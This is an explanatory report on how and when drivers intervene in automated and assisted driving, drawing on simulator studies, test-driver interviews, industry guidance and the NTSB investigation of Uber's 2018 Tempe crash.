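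In the version from *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, the total updates every tenth of a second:

new doubt = old doubt + *d* × *U* + noise.

Here *d* is how quickly this driver accumulates doubt, and *U* is a weighted sum of three differences. Two compare the automation's gap and relative speed with those the driver would keep, and the third is how late the driver expects to arrive.

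The model's data come from a driving simulator with 48 participants. Each drove by hand first, and then with a cautious and an aggressive automated driving style. They could switch the automation off at any time, and they earned a bonus for arriving in under three minutes without breaking traffic laws. They took over in 34 of the 48 automated drives in the analysis, 19 with the cautious style and 15 with the aggressive one. Takeovers clustered when traffic was speeding up again after a slowdown. Impatience can explain this pattern more easily than fear of a crash, especially with a bonus at stake.

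One weakness of this formula is that differences can only add to doubt. A driver whose car always keeps a slightly longer gap than they would like must eventually take over, however safely it drives. Dinparastdjadid's model avoids this by letting doubt leak away. If *A* is the doubt, *e* the evidence and *k* its weight, then apart from noise

d*A*/d*t* = *ke* − *CA*,

where *C* is the rate of leakage. Under constant evidence, doubt levels off at *ke*/*C*. With the value of 0.25 that Dinparastdjadid uses for *C*, it levels off at four times *ke*, so a driver whose bound is 1 never takes over if *ke* stays below 0.25. This seems a better description of an owner who has learned to live with the car's harmless habits.

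The bound may also fall as time runs out. Suppose doubt grows by 0.1 per second. With a fixed bound of 1, the driver takes over after 10 seconds. If the bound starts at 1 but falls by 0.15 per second, doubt reaches it after 4 seconds, at a level of only 0.4. The driver then acts sooner and on weaker evidence, but also intervenes more often when there is no need.

Dinparastdjadid used a falling bound to explain how people respond to takeover requests. Participants in a large moving-base simulator answered trivia questions on a tablet while a Level 3 system drove. When the system requested a takeover, they had 3, 6 or 9 seconds to respond. With the longer time budgets, drivers often took over when looming was still barely visible. Unlike a model in which drivers wait for a fixed amount of visual evidence, a falling bound can account for this, because the evidence they need shrinks over time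 until even a very small amount is enough.

The model matched the drivers' first action, braking or steering, in 96% of its simulations. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Dinparastdjadid fitted three adjustable values to each of the 235 takeovers separately, using the same outcomes that the model then reproduced. Different values could also produce the same result, so the takeover time alone doesn't show how suspicious a driver was from the start. A driver who starts with little doubt and whose bound falls fast can take over at the same moment as one who starts with more doubt and whose bound falls slowly.

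At Level 2, a silent failure comes with no takeover request, but the driver may still see a deadline, such as an approaching junction. Lowering the bound would then be sensible, because waiting is riskier near the last safe moment. Neither of these simulator studies tested whether supervising drivers do this.

### Needed and voluntary interventions

Drivers may also intervene when they have no doubt about safety, for instance because they want to go faster. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mandatory interventions from voluntary ones. An intervention is mandatory when the system's design calls for it, as when an adaptive cruise control that can't detect traffic lights approaches a red one. It is voluntary when the system can handle the situation but the driver would like it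 handled differently.

Voluntary and unneeded interventions differ slightly. If a driver brakes for fear that the car hasn't detected a cyclist, and it has, the intervention was unneeded, but the driver made it for safety and not just to adjust the car's driving style. Researchers often can't determine the reason from vehicle signals alone, so they have to ask the driver.

Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked 17 Porsche employees to explain each intervention soon after they made it (*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*). The drivers used a Level 1 system on their commutes for a week and spoke their reasons into a smartphone. The system controlled speed, slowed for bends and roundabouts, and followed the vehicle ahead, while the driver steered. The drivers made 3,335 interventions in 93 hours, or one every 1.7 minutes. The table gives each driver equal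 weight.

| Reason | Share of interventions | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% | Going slightly over the speed limit, taking a roundabout faster |
| Traffic beyond the system's limits | 27.7% | Giving way, braking for a red light |
| Wrong sensor or map data | 12.3% | A vehicle ahead that the system missed, a wrong speed limit |
| Other or unknown | 6.0% | Touching a control by accident |

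More than half of the interventions reflected driver preference, and many of them increased the car's speed. Speed adjustments on straight roads were the largest group, and in about 85% of these the driver went above the legal limit. Only about 3% of all interventions corrected for a vehicle ahead that the system had not detected. A high rate of intervention is therefore weak evidence that a car is dangerous or that its driver is cautious.

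These proportions won't hold for every system. The participants did the steering themselves, already knew the system well, and drove mostly on rural roads. A Level 2 system that also steers through city traffic can make more kinds of mistakes, and its driver may have more reason to fear them.

In Level 2 cars on American roads, too, few takeovers appear to be emergencies. Schwager (2026) reviews two such studies in *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback*. Gershon and colleagues recorded 2,610 takeovers with Super Cruise, Cadillac's hands-free motorway system, and found that drivers initiated 84% of them. Many of these only suspended the automatic steering, mainly because the driver changed lanes or pressed the accelerator. Yang and colleagues sorted 739 takeovers by Cadillac and Tesla drivers according to how the car moved. Speed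 and steering changed little in 467 of them (63%), and only 32 (4%) involved the strong braking and steering of an evasive manoeuvre. Neither team asked the drivers why they took over, so a gentle takeover could still have been a response to a real worry.

Among the 17 Porsche drivers, those who intervened more often tended to be less satisfied. The rank correlation between interventions per minute and satisfaction was −0.60. It was −0.53 for interventions in situations that the system could handle, and −0.32 for those beyond its limits, though the latter was statistically unreliable. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers are more forgiving when they know that the system was not designed to handle the situation. With so few drivers, the difference between the last two correlations could easily be chance. Drivers who already dislike the system may also intervene more often.

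The 2026 experiment by Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues gives better evidence that driving style matters. In a simulator, 43 people drove a rural road with the standard system and then with one that had learned from their earlier interventions. Interventions fell from 54.7% to 23.0% of driving time, and average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. The route had no situations beyond the system's limits, so interventions fell because the car drove more as people wanted, not because it handled danger better.

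Part of that drop occurred because the adaptive system kept each driver's speed settings from one drive to the next, so drivers no longer had to repeat them. The share of time drivers spent pressing a pedal fell less, from 22.3% to 12.0%. Everyone also drove the standard system first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

### The reasons drivers give

On city streets, drivers mention danger more often. Nordhoff sorted Tesla users' reasons for disengagements, by the driver or by the system, into 35 groups and counted mentions of each. Turns came up most often (186 mentions), followed by objects and events on or near the road (149) and expected failures of the automation (138). Behaviour that seemed unnatural or unlike a human driver's came up 22 times. The counts are based on key words that appeared near each other in the transcripts, so they show what people talked about,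 not how often they took over for each reason. Most of the interviewees used an early beta version of FSD, which made mistakes that later versions may not make.

Drivers who intervene because they expect a failure come closest to the early-intervention policy, because they act before the car has done anything wrong. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) quotes a driver who was unsure whether the car would accelerate properly through a gap in oncoming traffic and pressed the accelerator because "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out". Another driver took over at a turn although a passenger thought the car would have made it. Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some of these interventions may have been unnecessary.

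Drivers also took over when passengers were uncomfortable, or to avoid confusing or angering other road users. One driver turned FSD off near a woman with a dog, expecting the car to miss them but to make an embarrassingly bad turn. In the threshold formula, letting the automation continue had a social cost even if the car drove safely.

Some drivers switch the system off in advance so that they don't have to decide whether to intervene. In *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2025), 35 American users of Level 2 systems described when they drove without them. They named roadworks and places with many pedestrians, and some preferred manual control because they would be responsible for any accident. In town, some saw no point in using a system they had to switch back on after braking for each stop sign. Several of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees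 drove manually when they were tired because supervising FSD demanded too much attention.

### Which policy drivers resemble

At junctions and near pedestrians, the interviewees nearly follow the early-intervention policy. They take over because the car might fail, often before it has begun the manoeuvre, and some never let it attempt the manoeuvre at all. Many do the same on unfamiliar roads. One of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees kept FSD on "a very short leash" in places where they had not tested it. These early takeovers fit the low threshold for situations where a mistake can kill someone, such as a left turn across traffic.

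When following another car, drivers let the automation do more but still usually intervene with time to spare. In the ADAS-TO clips with a vehicle ahead and a closing gap, the lowest time-to-collision had a median of 12.8 seconds in the five seconds before disengagement and 8.7 seconds in the five seconds after. In the motorway scene at the start, time-to-collision passed through those values between one and two seconds after the car ahead began to brake, when an alert driver still had time to stop. Close calls and hard braking were rare, which suggests that most drivers don't wait until the danger is clear. Time-to-collision fell below 2 seconds after only 142 of 3,662 takeovers with usable data, or about 4%. Drivers braked harder than 5 metres per second squared in about 1.5% of takeovers.

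The exceptions look much more like late intervention. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 clips with small safety margins, abrupt movements or strong driver responses. The most common situation, seen in 323 clips, was a car closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In these cases, the median lowest time-to-collision after takeover was 2.5 seconds, and 17% of the drivers braked harder than 5 metres per second squared. In 97 clips, the video showed a vehicle ahead that the recorded signals missed, picked up late or described inconsistently. In one clip, the car barely slowed for much of the approach before the driver braked sharply.

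These drivers may have deliberately waited for the automation to brake, or they may not have been watching. Only the first would be a policy of intervening late, but the dataset has no video of the driver, so it can't distinguish the two.

None of these studies counts the doubts that drivers never act on. Someone who takes over early twenty times a month may have let the car continue through hundreds of scenes that worried them slightly, which would mean it takes much more than "any doubt" to make them intervene. Missed interventions are also hard to count, because a driver who fails to respond, as some have in test-track trials, may leave no disengagement for a logger to record, especially if the danger passes by luck.

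## What professional test drivers are told to do, and what they do

Some companies tell their test drivers to take over as soon as anything feels wrong, while others ask them to hold back.

### How test drivers decide

*Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) found that some companies tell test drivers to take over promptly, while others tell them to wait longer. The study interviewed 26 test drivers in China who, between them, had worked for eight companies, supervising Level 3 and Level 4 prototypes on city roads. One driver's manager insisted on a prompt takeover whenever something felt wrong, because testing the car's limits put the driver and company property at risk. Another driver's company wanted its drivers to be "less sensitive to takeovers", because a driver who acts at once never finds out exactly what the car was doing wrong. Companies that put safe testing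 first tended to give the first instruction, and those that cared more about efficiency and good takeover data tended to give the second.

Drivers mostly followed their company's instructions when little was at stake, but said they ignored them in an emergency. Twenty-one of the 26 drivers preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be right. One would overrule the car even after it had been right in many earlier disagreements.

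The drivers gave several reasons for taking over before they were sure of an error. They feared injury and liability for an accident. Some felt safer with the wheel in their hands, though that doesn't show they were safer. A better reason is that most could not work out quickly enough what the car had decided or why. A driver who can't see that the car has planned to brake has to act on their own estimate of the danger, and under the threshold formula it is then better to step in early.

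If drivers follow instinct in emergencies, an order to be less sensitive mainly affects what they do before they recognise an emergency. It gives them a reason to watch odd behaviour a little longer before taking over. One driver admitted to occasionally breaking the rules by letting the car continue to behave strangely on an empty road, out of curiosity. These accounts depend on what drivers remembered and were willing to tell Chu and colleagues, who did not compare them with vehicle logs.

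### Learning where the car is weak

The drivers' training lasted from a few weeks to a few months and moved from proving grounds to busy streets. Some of it was demanding, and one driver said about half of their group failed the exams. But many found that the theory did little to help them predict what the car would do. One had learned from the company that the radar often misses low objects, but could use that knowledge only after an obstacle in the road had frightened them. Another needed about a year to get to know the car.

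Software updates undo part of that learning. One driver said engineers describe a new version only roughly and do not know when it might malfunction. Another driver almost hit an obstacle while testing a car that an engineer had just said was fixed.

Test drivers learn from one another. They compare navigation and perception problems with colleagues and question the engineers who ride along. One driver befriended helpful engineers, hoping to share a car with them more often. But this informal exchange loses information. A driver who was afraid of looking incompetent asked colleagues instead of the manager, and they did not always know the answer. Another did not share guesses about faults until certain of them. A company that wants drivers to act on slight doubts has good reason to collect those doubts, including those that turn out to be wrong.

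### Pressure and blame

Accident rates were the most important factor in the drivers' appraisals, and eight of the 26 drivers said they could be punished or dismissed for an accident. Chinese traffic law held the test driver responsible even for violations that the automation caused. One driver's company paid some compensation for such penalties but could not restore the lost licence points. Two-thirds of the drivers thought their company divided responsibility unfairly.

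The rules could also discourage drivers from intervening at the last second. Some companies accepted full responsibility for a collision if the automation was on and nobody had interfered. A driver who expected a crash anyway could then avoid responsibility by doing nothing. The drivers who discussed this said they would take over regardless. One said drivers are at fault either way, because they become involved in the accident if they intervene and neglect their duty if they don't.

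Most of the drivers (24) said supervising took much more attention than driving by hand, and few had noticed their attention fading. They usually supervised for no more than an hour at a time, on unpredictable city streets, which may have helped them stay attentive. Chu and colleagues add that drivers might not have wanted to admit lapses.

### What the written guidance asks for

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, has published detailed voluntary guidance for companies that employ test drivers (AVSC, 2019). The consortium gives drivers one responsibility, the safe operation of the vehicle, and recommends training to help them "take control prior to a potentially unsafe condition". It also recommends that companies choose people who expect the automation to fail and who do not relax after repeated successes. SAE International incorporated this guidance into *J3018*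 (2020), which it changed from an information report to a recommended practice.

AVSC recommends training drivers in stages. Recruits start with classroom lessons and manual driving on a closed course, then learn how the automation senses the road and where it falls short. Back on the closed course, trainers make the automation fail on purpose so that drivers see faults before they meet them in traffic. AVSC says companies should never do this on public roads. Drivers must pass a written test and a track assessment before they supervise on the road, at first under experienced staff. Daily or more frequent briefings cover software changes and known limitations, which the drivers in Chu's study often had to find out for themselves.

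AVSC suggests a 15-minute break every two hours as a baseline, adjusted for the difficulty of the roads and the maturity of the system. It recommends at least two people in the car during early testing, so that the driver can concentrate on safety while the other person helps to monitor the systems. It also asks for some form of driver monitoring. If the monitoring system gives no live warnings, the company should review the recordings periodically.

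SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) adds a formal skill endorsement for test drivers and has an outside administrator keep the records.

Britain leaves more to the company. The UK government's *Code of Practice* (2023) called for a driver who knows the system's limits and can "anticipate the need to intervene". The driver had to watch both the road and the vehicle's systems, ready to resume control even without a takeover request. The code said companies should prevent fatigue, possibly by limiting hours, and consider a second driver, but it set no figure for either. The Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019) records a revision on 24 June 2026 to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements". The UK government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) describes a separate scheme for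 pilots without a safety driver.

AVSC's wording and the 2023 code both suggest that drivers should intervene early, because a driver who has to anticipate a failure can't wait until it is obvious. But neither specifies how much doubt justifies intervening. If the car drifts slightly towards a cyclist, the driver still has to decide whether that is already a potentially unsafe condition.

The AVSC guidance covers tests of Level 4 and Level 5 systems and expressly excludes Levels 1 to 3, and the 2023 British code excludes tests of driver-assistance systems. A company testing a Level 2 system on public roads can therefore fall outside both, although its test drivers face much the same task as those testing more automated systems.

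### Project Rodeo

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a partially automated system. In October 2024 Business Insider reported on Project Rodeo, a specialised team of Tesla test drivers (also covered in The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever*). Drivers on the project's "critical intervention" team told Business Insider that they were trained to wait as long as possible before taking over. Some said they were told afterwards that they had taken over too soon.

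Tesla engineers said test drivers wait to intervene because the longer the car drives itself, the more data the engineers get about what it does in a difficult situation. Safety experts answered that waiting might speed up development but endangers the test drivers and everyone else on the road. Those other people have not agreed to take part in a test, and cannot tell that a driver near them is delaying intervention.

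These accounts come from individual drivers, so they do not establish how late people on the team usually intervened or how often they came close to a crash. But the reported feedback is worrying, because a supervisor can look at the data after almost any successful intervention and find that the driver had some time left. Only a near miss or a crash shows that the driver should have acted earlier. If drivers mostly hear that they intervened too soon, they will intervene closer to the last safe moment without learning when it is.

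That leaves little room. Suppose a driver's timing is normally distributed around the moment they aim for, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds.

| Margin before the last safe moment (seconds) | Share of interventions that come too late |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,300 |

Even a one-second margin may not be enough for a whole team. If 100 drivers each faced five such situations per shift, one of them would be late about every five days. The 0.3 seconds is assumed, and drivers who misjudge the situation altogether will do worse.

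### The Tempe crash

Uber's test programme in Arizona trained its drivers to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal so they could act quickly. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its prototypes, a modified Volvo XC90, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the timeline of the crash from the car's data and cameras.

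| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The test driver looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The automation detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, with the pedestrian where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 | The automation recognises an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The test driver looks up |
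| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the automation plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The test driver begins to steer left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). It had tracked her for more than five seconds without identifying her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into its path. Its software also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

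An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash. The car was travelling at roughly 19 metres per second, and the road allowed braking at about 9 metres per second squared. Stopping would have taken 19² / (2 × 9), or about 20 metres, which the car covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. From the end of the curve, a driver therefore had about 2.8 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking, which is within the 2 to 4 seconds that the NTSB gives. A driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react could have watched the pedestrian for more than a second and still stopped. The test driver looked up slightly too late to stop in time, even by braking instantly.

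The driver's phone, which she had placed at the bottom of the centre console before setting off, streamed a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she did so 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest glance, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that drivers use to interact with the automation, but its data showed that she had not touched it around that time.

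The Uber test driver had completed three weeks of training and supervised this route 73 times, and Uber had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, and she had been on public roads for only 39 minutes when the crash happened. About 19 minutes earlier, the system had warned her that it was disengaging, and she had taken control within three seconds. She could respond quickly to a warning, but the system gave her none about the pedestrian until 0.2 seconds before impact.

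The NTSB calls her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which it says is more likely when a system seldom fails. That explanation only partly fits Uber's prototypes, because drivers had to intervene about once every 13 miles, or nearly once per lap of the 11.2-mile test route. Perhaps most of those failures were harmless or came with a warning. But a driver who streams television is also breaking a rule, however often the system fails.

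### Uber's oversight and design choices

Nobody at Uber seems to have noticed her phone use. The car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of her before the crash. A check could have been quick, because she was looking at the console 34% of the time while the car was moving on that trip. Ten images chosen at random from that time would have had a 98% chance of including at least one of her looking down.

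Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found that 18 test drivers had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber rarely checked for violations, so other drivers probably broke the policy too.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this removed someone who could have spotted a hazard and whose presence reminded the driver of the job. The remaining driver also sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. According to *I get and review Tesla FSD*, a blog review that recalls the crash, most people thought the cars' record was far too poor for such a change.

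Uber's software relied on the driver in emergencies. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g (about 7 metres per second squared), the software delayed braking for one second so that a false alarm could clear or the driver could act. If braking within that limit still could not prevent the crash, the car then slowed only gently. In Tempe, stopping from 1.2 seconds away would have taken about 0.8 g, more than Uber's limit but less than the 0.92 g that police measured on that road. Immediate full braking might just have stopped the car in time, and would have made any impact less severe.

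The one-second pause could help only if the driver had already seen the danger, because it was shorter than many drivers' reaction times and the alert sounded only when it ended.

Uber said it had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", according to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of NTSB's first findings. With emergency braking on, a prototype that mistakes harmless objects for obstacles would brake hard unnecessarily, and a vehicle behind might hit it. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. NTSB does not list pressure on staff to deliver smoother rides among the causes of the Tempe crash.

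Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its own automation was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between two sets of commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results may be somewhat optimistic because the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

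The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. When Uber resumed tests in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and added a camera system that alerted the driver and reported to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's safety systems on, dropped the one-second pause, and restricted its cars to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

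### When each order is defensible

The written guidance and the companies differ on crew and working time as well as on when to intervene.

| Source of the rule | People in the car | Time supervising | When to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry best practice, 2019 | At least two in early testing | 15-minute break every 2 hours | Before a potentially unsafe condition |
| British code, 2023 | Consider more than one driver | Company manages fatigue | When necessary, anticipating the need |
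| Uber before the crash | One, from autumn 2017 | Break after at most 4.5 hours | Quickly, with hands and foot ready |
| Uber after the crash | Two | At most 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat | In an emergency |
| Chinese companies, 2022 | One, sometimes with engineers | Usually up to an hour | At once, or less readily |

Telling test drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt suits most testing on public roads, because they can follow that order without knowing exactly how much time is left. It works only if the company accepts unneeded interventions without complaint and uses simulation to find out what the car would have done. Drivers also have to know what is around them before they steer. In one of Uber's earlier crashes, a test driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane, steered away and hit a parked car. That was probably better than a head-on collision,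 but it shows why drivers should be told to brake rather than steer when either would work.

Telling drivers to wait before intervening requires much stricter conditions. The company has to work out beforehand the last moment at which the driver can safely intervene, and set a fixed limit well ahead of it, such as a distance from the obstacle, because a driver told to wait "as long as possible" has to guess. At 30 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared must start responding about 18 metres from an obstacle to stop in time, or about 27 metres with a one-second margin. Supervisors also have to tell drivers when they used up part of the margin, as readily as when they intervened early.

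Waiting to intervene can be dangerous even at low speed. At 30 km/h, a driver who responds half a second after the last safe moment hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h. Waiting may be acceptable when the obstacle is a foam dummy on a test track or the worst outcome is an awkward stop on an empty road, but not when the car could hit a pedestrian. A company that wants to see how its car behaves near people should therefore test it on a track or in simulation.

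## Why attentive drivers still act too late or wrongly

The test driver in Tempe was looking at her console instead of the road, but drivers who watch the road can crash too. In 2018 Victor and colleagues published experiments from a Swedish test track in which more than a quarter of the drivers who met an obstacle hit it, although nearly all of them were looking ahead.

### Eyes on the road

Victor and colleagues tested 106 drivers. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues analysed video of 76 of them from two experiments. Each of the 76 supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes while it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The Volvo appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was controlling it, a method researchers call Wizard of Oz.

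The drivers knew they had to supervise the car. Sixty had received classroom training and the other 16 written instructions, with examples of things the car could not handle, such as objects in the lane. During the drive, a researcher watched their eyes on video and triggered a reminder when they looked away too long or too often.

After half an hour, the Volvo came over a crest and an obstacle, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, appeared about 206 metres, or 11 seconds, ahead. The car in front soon hid it again, then suddenly changed lanes when the obstacle was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The Volvo didn't brake or give a warning. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked at 8 metres per second squared could have stopped in about 53 metres, and steering around the obstacle was easier.

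Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed. All but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked.

On the test track, 8 of the 30 drivers who met the inflatable car hit it (27%), and 13 of the 46 who met the garbage bag hit the bag (28%). The similar rates suggest that drivers did not hit the bag simply because they thought it wasn't worth avoiding. But the inflatable car was harmless too, and all the drivers knew they were in a study, so the crash rate on a real road could be quite different.

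Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not noticeably reduce crashes. Of the 30 drivers with this requirement, 9 crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 without it (26%). Among the 60 drivers with classroom training, the two groups also began to steer at about the same time. With so few drivers, a difference of 15 percentage points in crash rates in either direction could have gone undetected.

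Holding the wheel may matter more when the car steers wrongly. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Llaneras and colleagues in which the car drifted out of its lane without alerting the driver. Drivers coped better if the system had made them hold the wheel after they ignored reminders to look at the road. A driver already holding the wheel can feel it turn and resist it, but there is no such cue when the car drives straight at an obstacle.

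The attention reminders and the training did not prevent the crashes either. Every driver was subject to the reminders, so the experiments can't show how many more would have crashed without them.

Drivers who later crashed had looked at the road less just before the crest, about 70% of the time compared with about 86% for the others. An analysis by Tivesten and colleagues found that most of the drivers who crashed had also paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. They were looking at the obstacle by the time they hit it, but they may have been less aware of what was happening around them.

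### Expecting the car to act

After the conflict, drivers rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle it. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. Of those who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act, although the instructions had told them otherwise. Victor and colleagues therefore attribute the crashes to drivers expecting the car to avoid the obstacle, not to drivers failing to see it.

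The drivers gave these ratings after they had crashed or avoided the obstacle, which weakens the evidence. A driver who has just hit a garbage bag has a reason to say they were counting on the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing only as an association.

An experiment on adaptive cruise control by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019), which Pipkorn and colleagues also discuss, measured when drivers braked instead of relying on such ratings. When the car ahead braked and the adaptive system failed without warning, its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, which holds a speed and never brakes for traffic. Both groups saw the same thing, but users of the adaptive system let the car ahead loom larger before they acted, presumably because they were waiting for their own car to brake.

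But expectation can't be the whole explanation. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) told 48 drivers that their simulated car could not detect or respond to any hazard. The drivers went through a city at 30 mph, both manually and with hands-off Level 2 automation. Pedestrians walked towards the road and sometimes crossed it, and an oncoming car sometimes turned across the driver's path. Most people reacted before a potential hazard became a real one when driving manually, but tended to react afterwards when the automation was on.

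The experiment's rules may explain part of this delay, because drivers had to keep the automation on as much as possible. Someone driving by hand can ease off the accelerator for a pedestrian who may or may not step out. In the automated drives, touching the brake switched the system off, and the driver then had to switch it back on. Owners face a milder version of this inconvenience whenever they slow down as a precaution. Lee and colleagues also point to the loss of physical involvement. Someone steering by hand is constantly turning what they see into small movements, while a supervising driver has to start that process from scratch.

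### Why silent failures take longer to notice

A takeover request makes it clear that the driver needs to intervene. In a silent failure, the car still holds its lane and speed, so it looks and feels the same as it did a moment earlier.

Pipkorn and colleagues distinguish a silent failure, in which the system does not work as intended, from a limitation that the manufacturer has declared, such as not detecting objects in the lane. The Volvo's drivers encountered a limitation by this definition. The two look the same to the driver, who gets no warning in either case.

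As in the motorway scene, a moment without braking is only weak evidence of failure. How quickly doubt should grow depends on how much doubt the driver had to begin with. Let *q* be the driver's initial probability that the car will fail to brake for the obstacle, and *F* the share of cases in which a working system would already be braking by now. If the car has not braked, the probability of a failure becomes

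*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *F*)).

The table compares a driver who starts out 99% sure that the car will brake with one who is 80% sure.

| Share of cases in which a working system would already be braking | Probability of failure, starting at 1% | Probability of failure, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 20% |
| 50% | 2% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% | 71% |
| 99% | 50% | 96% |

If the car has not begun braking by the time a working system would have done so in nine cases out of ten, the sceptical driver is fairly sure that something is wrong, while the trusting driver still thinks the car will probably cope. Both interpret the evidence reasonably, but the trusting driver is wrong to wait until a failure seems likely. With an obstacle ahead and the figures used earlier, a 1% chance of failure is already a hundred times the threshold for intervening.

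NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving fails silently in poor visibility, without recognising that it is impaired or warning the driver. Such a fault would leave drivers without a warning when they cannot see well either. The agency counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, in the preliminary stage and has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis.

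In a separate inquiry into traffic violations by the same system, NHTSA is examining whether the car shows what it is about to do early enough for a driver to "safely supervise the automated driving task". A display showing that the car is about to go through a red light would let the driver notice the error before the car enters the junction.

### From seeing to steering

To respond to a problem by steering, a driver has to perceive it, understand that the car won't deal with it, decide what to do, and move. Video can't show a decision, but Pipkorn and colleagues recorded three visible signs of the response: a look or movement of surprise, the first hand on the wheel, and the start of steering. The differences between the median times of these signs give a rough idea of how long each part of the response took.

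| Part of the response | Closest measurement | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | First view of the obstacle to surprise | 2.5 for the inflatable car, 4.5 for the bag |
| Understanding and deciding | Surprise to first hand on the wheel | 4.9 with low trust, 6.3 with high trust |
| Moving | First hand on the wheel to steering | 0.5 with low trust, 0.1 with high trust |

These figures are differences between group medians, not times for individual drivers, and those for the hands exclude drivers already holding the wheel. The middle row also includes several seconds in which the car in front hid the obstacle. A cautious driver who had already seen something in the road could have slowed down during those seconds, but only six of the 76 drivers braked at any point.

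Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, more than seven seconds before reaching the obstacle. But those with low trust began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and those with high trust 1.1 seconds before, so the groups differed mainly in how long they took to understand and decide. This may also be why requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made so little difference, since doing so can shorten only the movement, which is the quickest part of the response.

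Starting 0.8 seconds later makes the manoeuvre much harder. Moving a car sideways by *y* metres in *t* seconds takes a steady sideways acceleration of about 2*y*/*t*². To move 2 metres, a driver who starts 1.9 seconds before the obstacle needs 1.1 m/s², which feels like an ordinary bend. A driver who starts at 1.1 seconds needs 3.3 m/s², three times as much. Starting at 0.7 seconds takes about 8 m/s², close to the limit of the tyres on a dry road, and the driver still has to straighten the car afterwards.

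Most published response times come from a different situation, Level 3 driving, in which the car asks the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on Level 3 driving in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They define takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees. An earlier analysis they cite puts the average at 2.72 seconds, with individual study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, drivers took 1.14 seconds on average.

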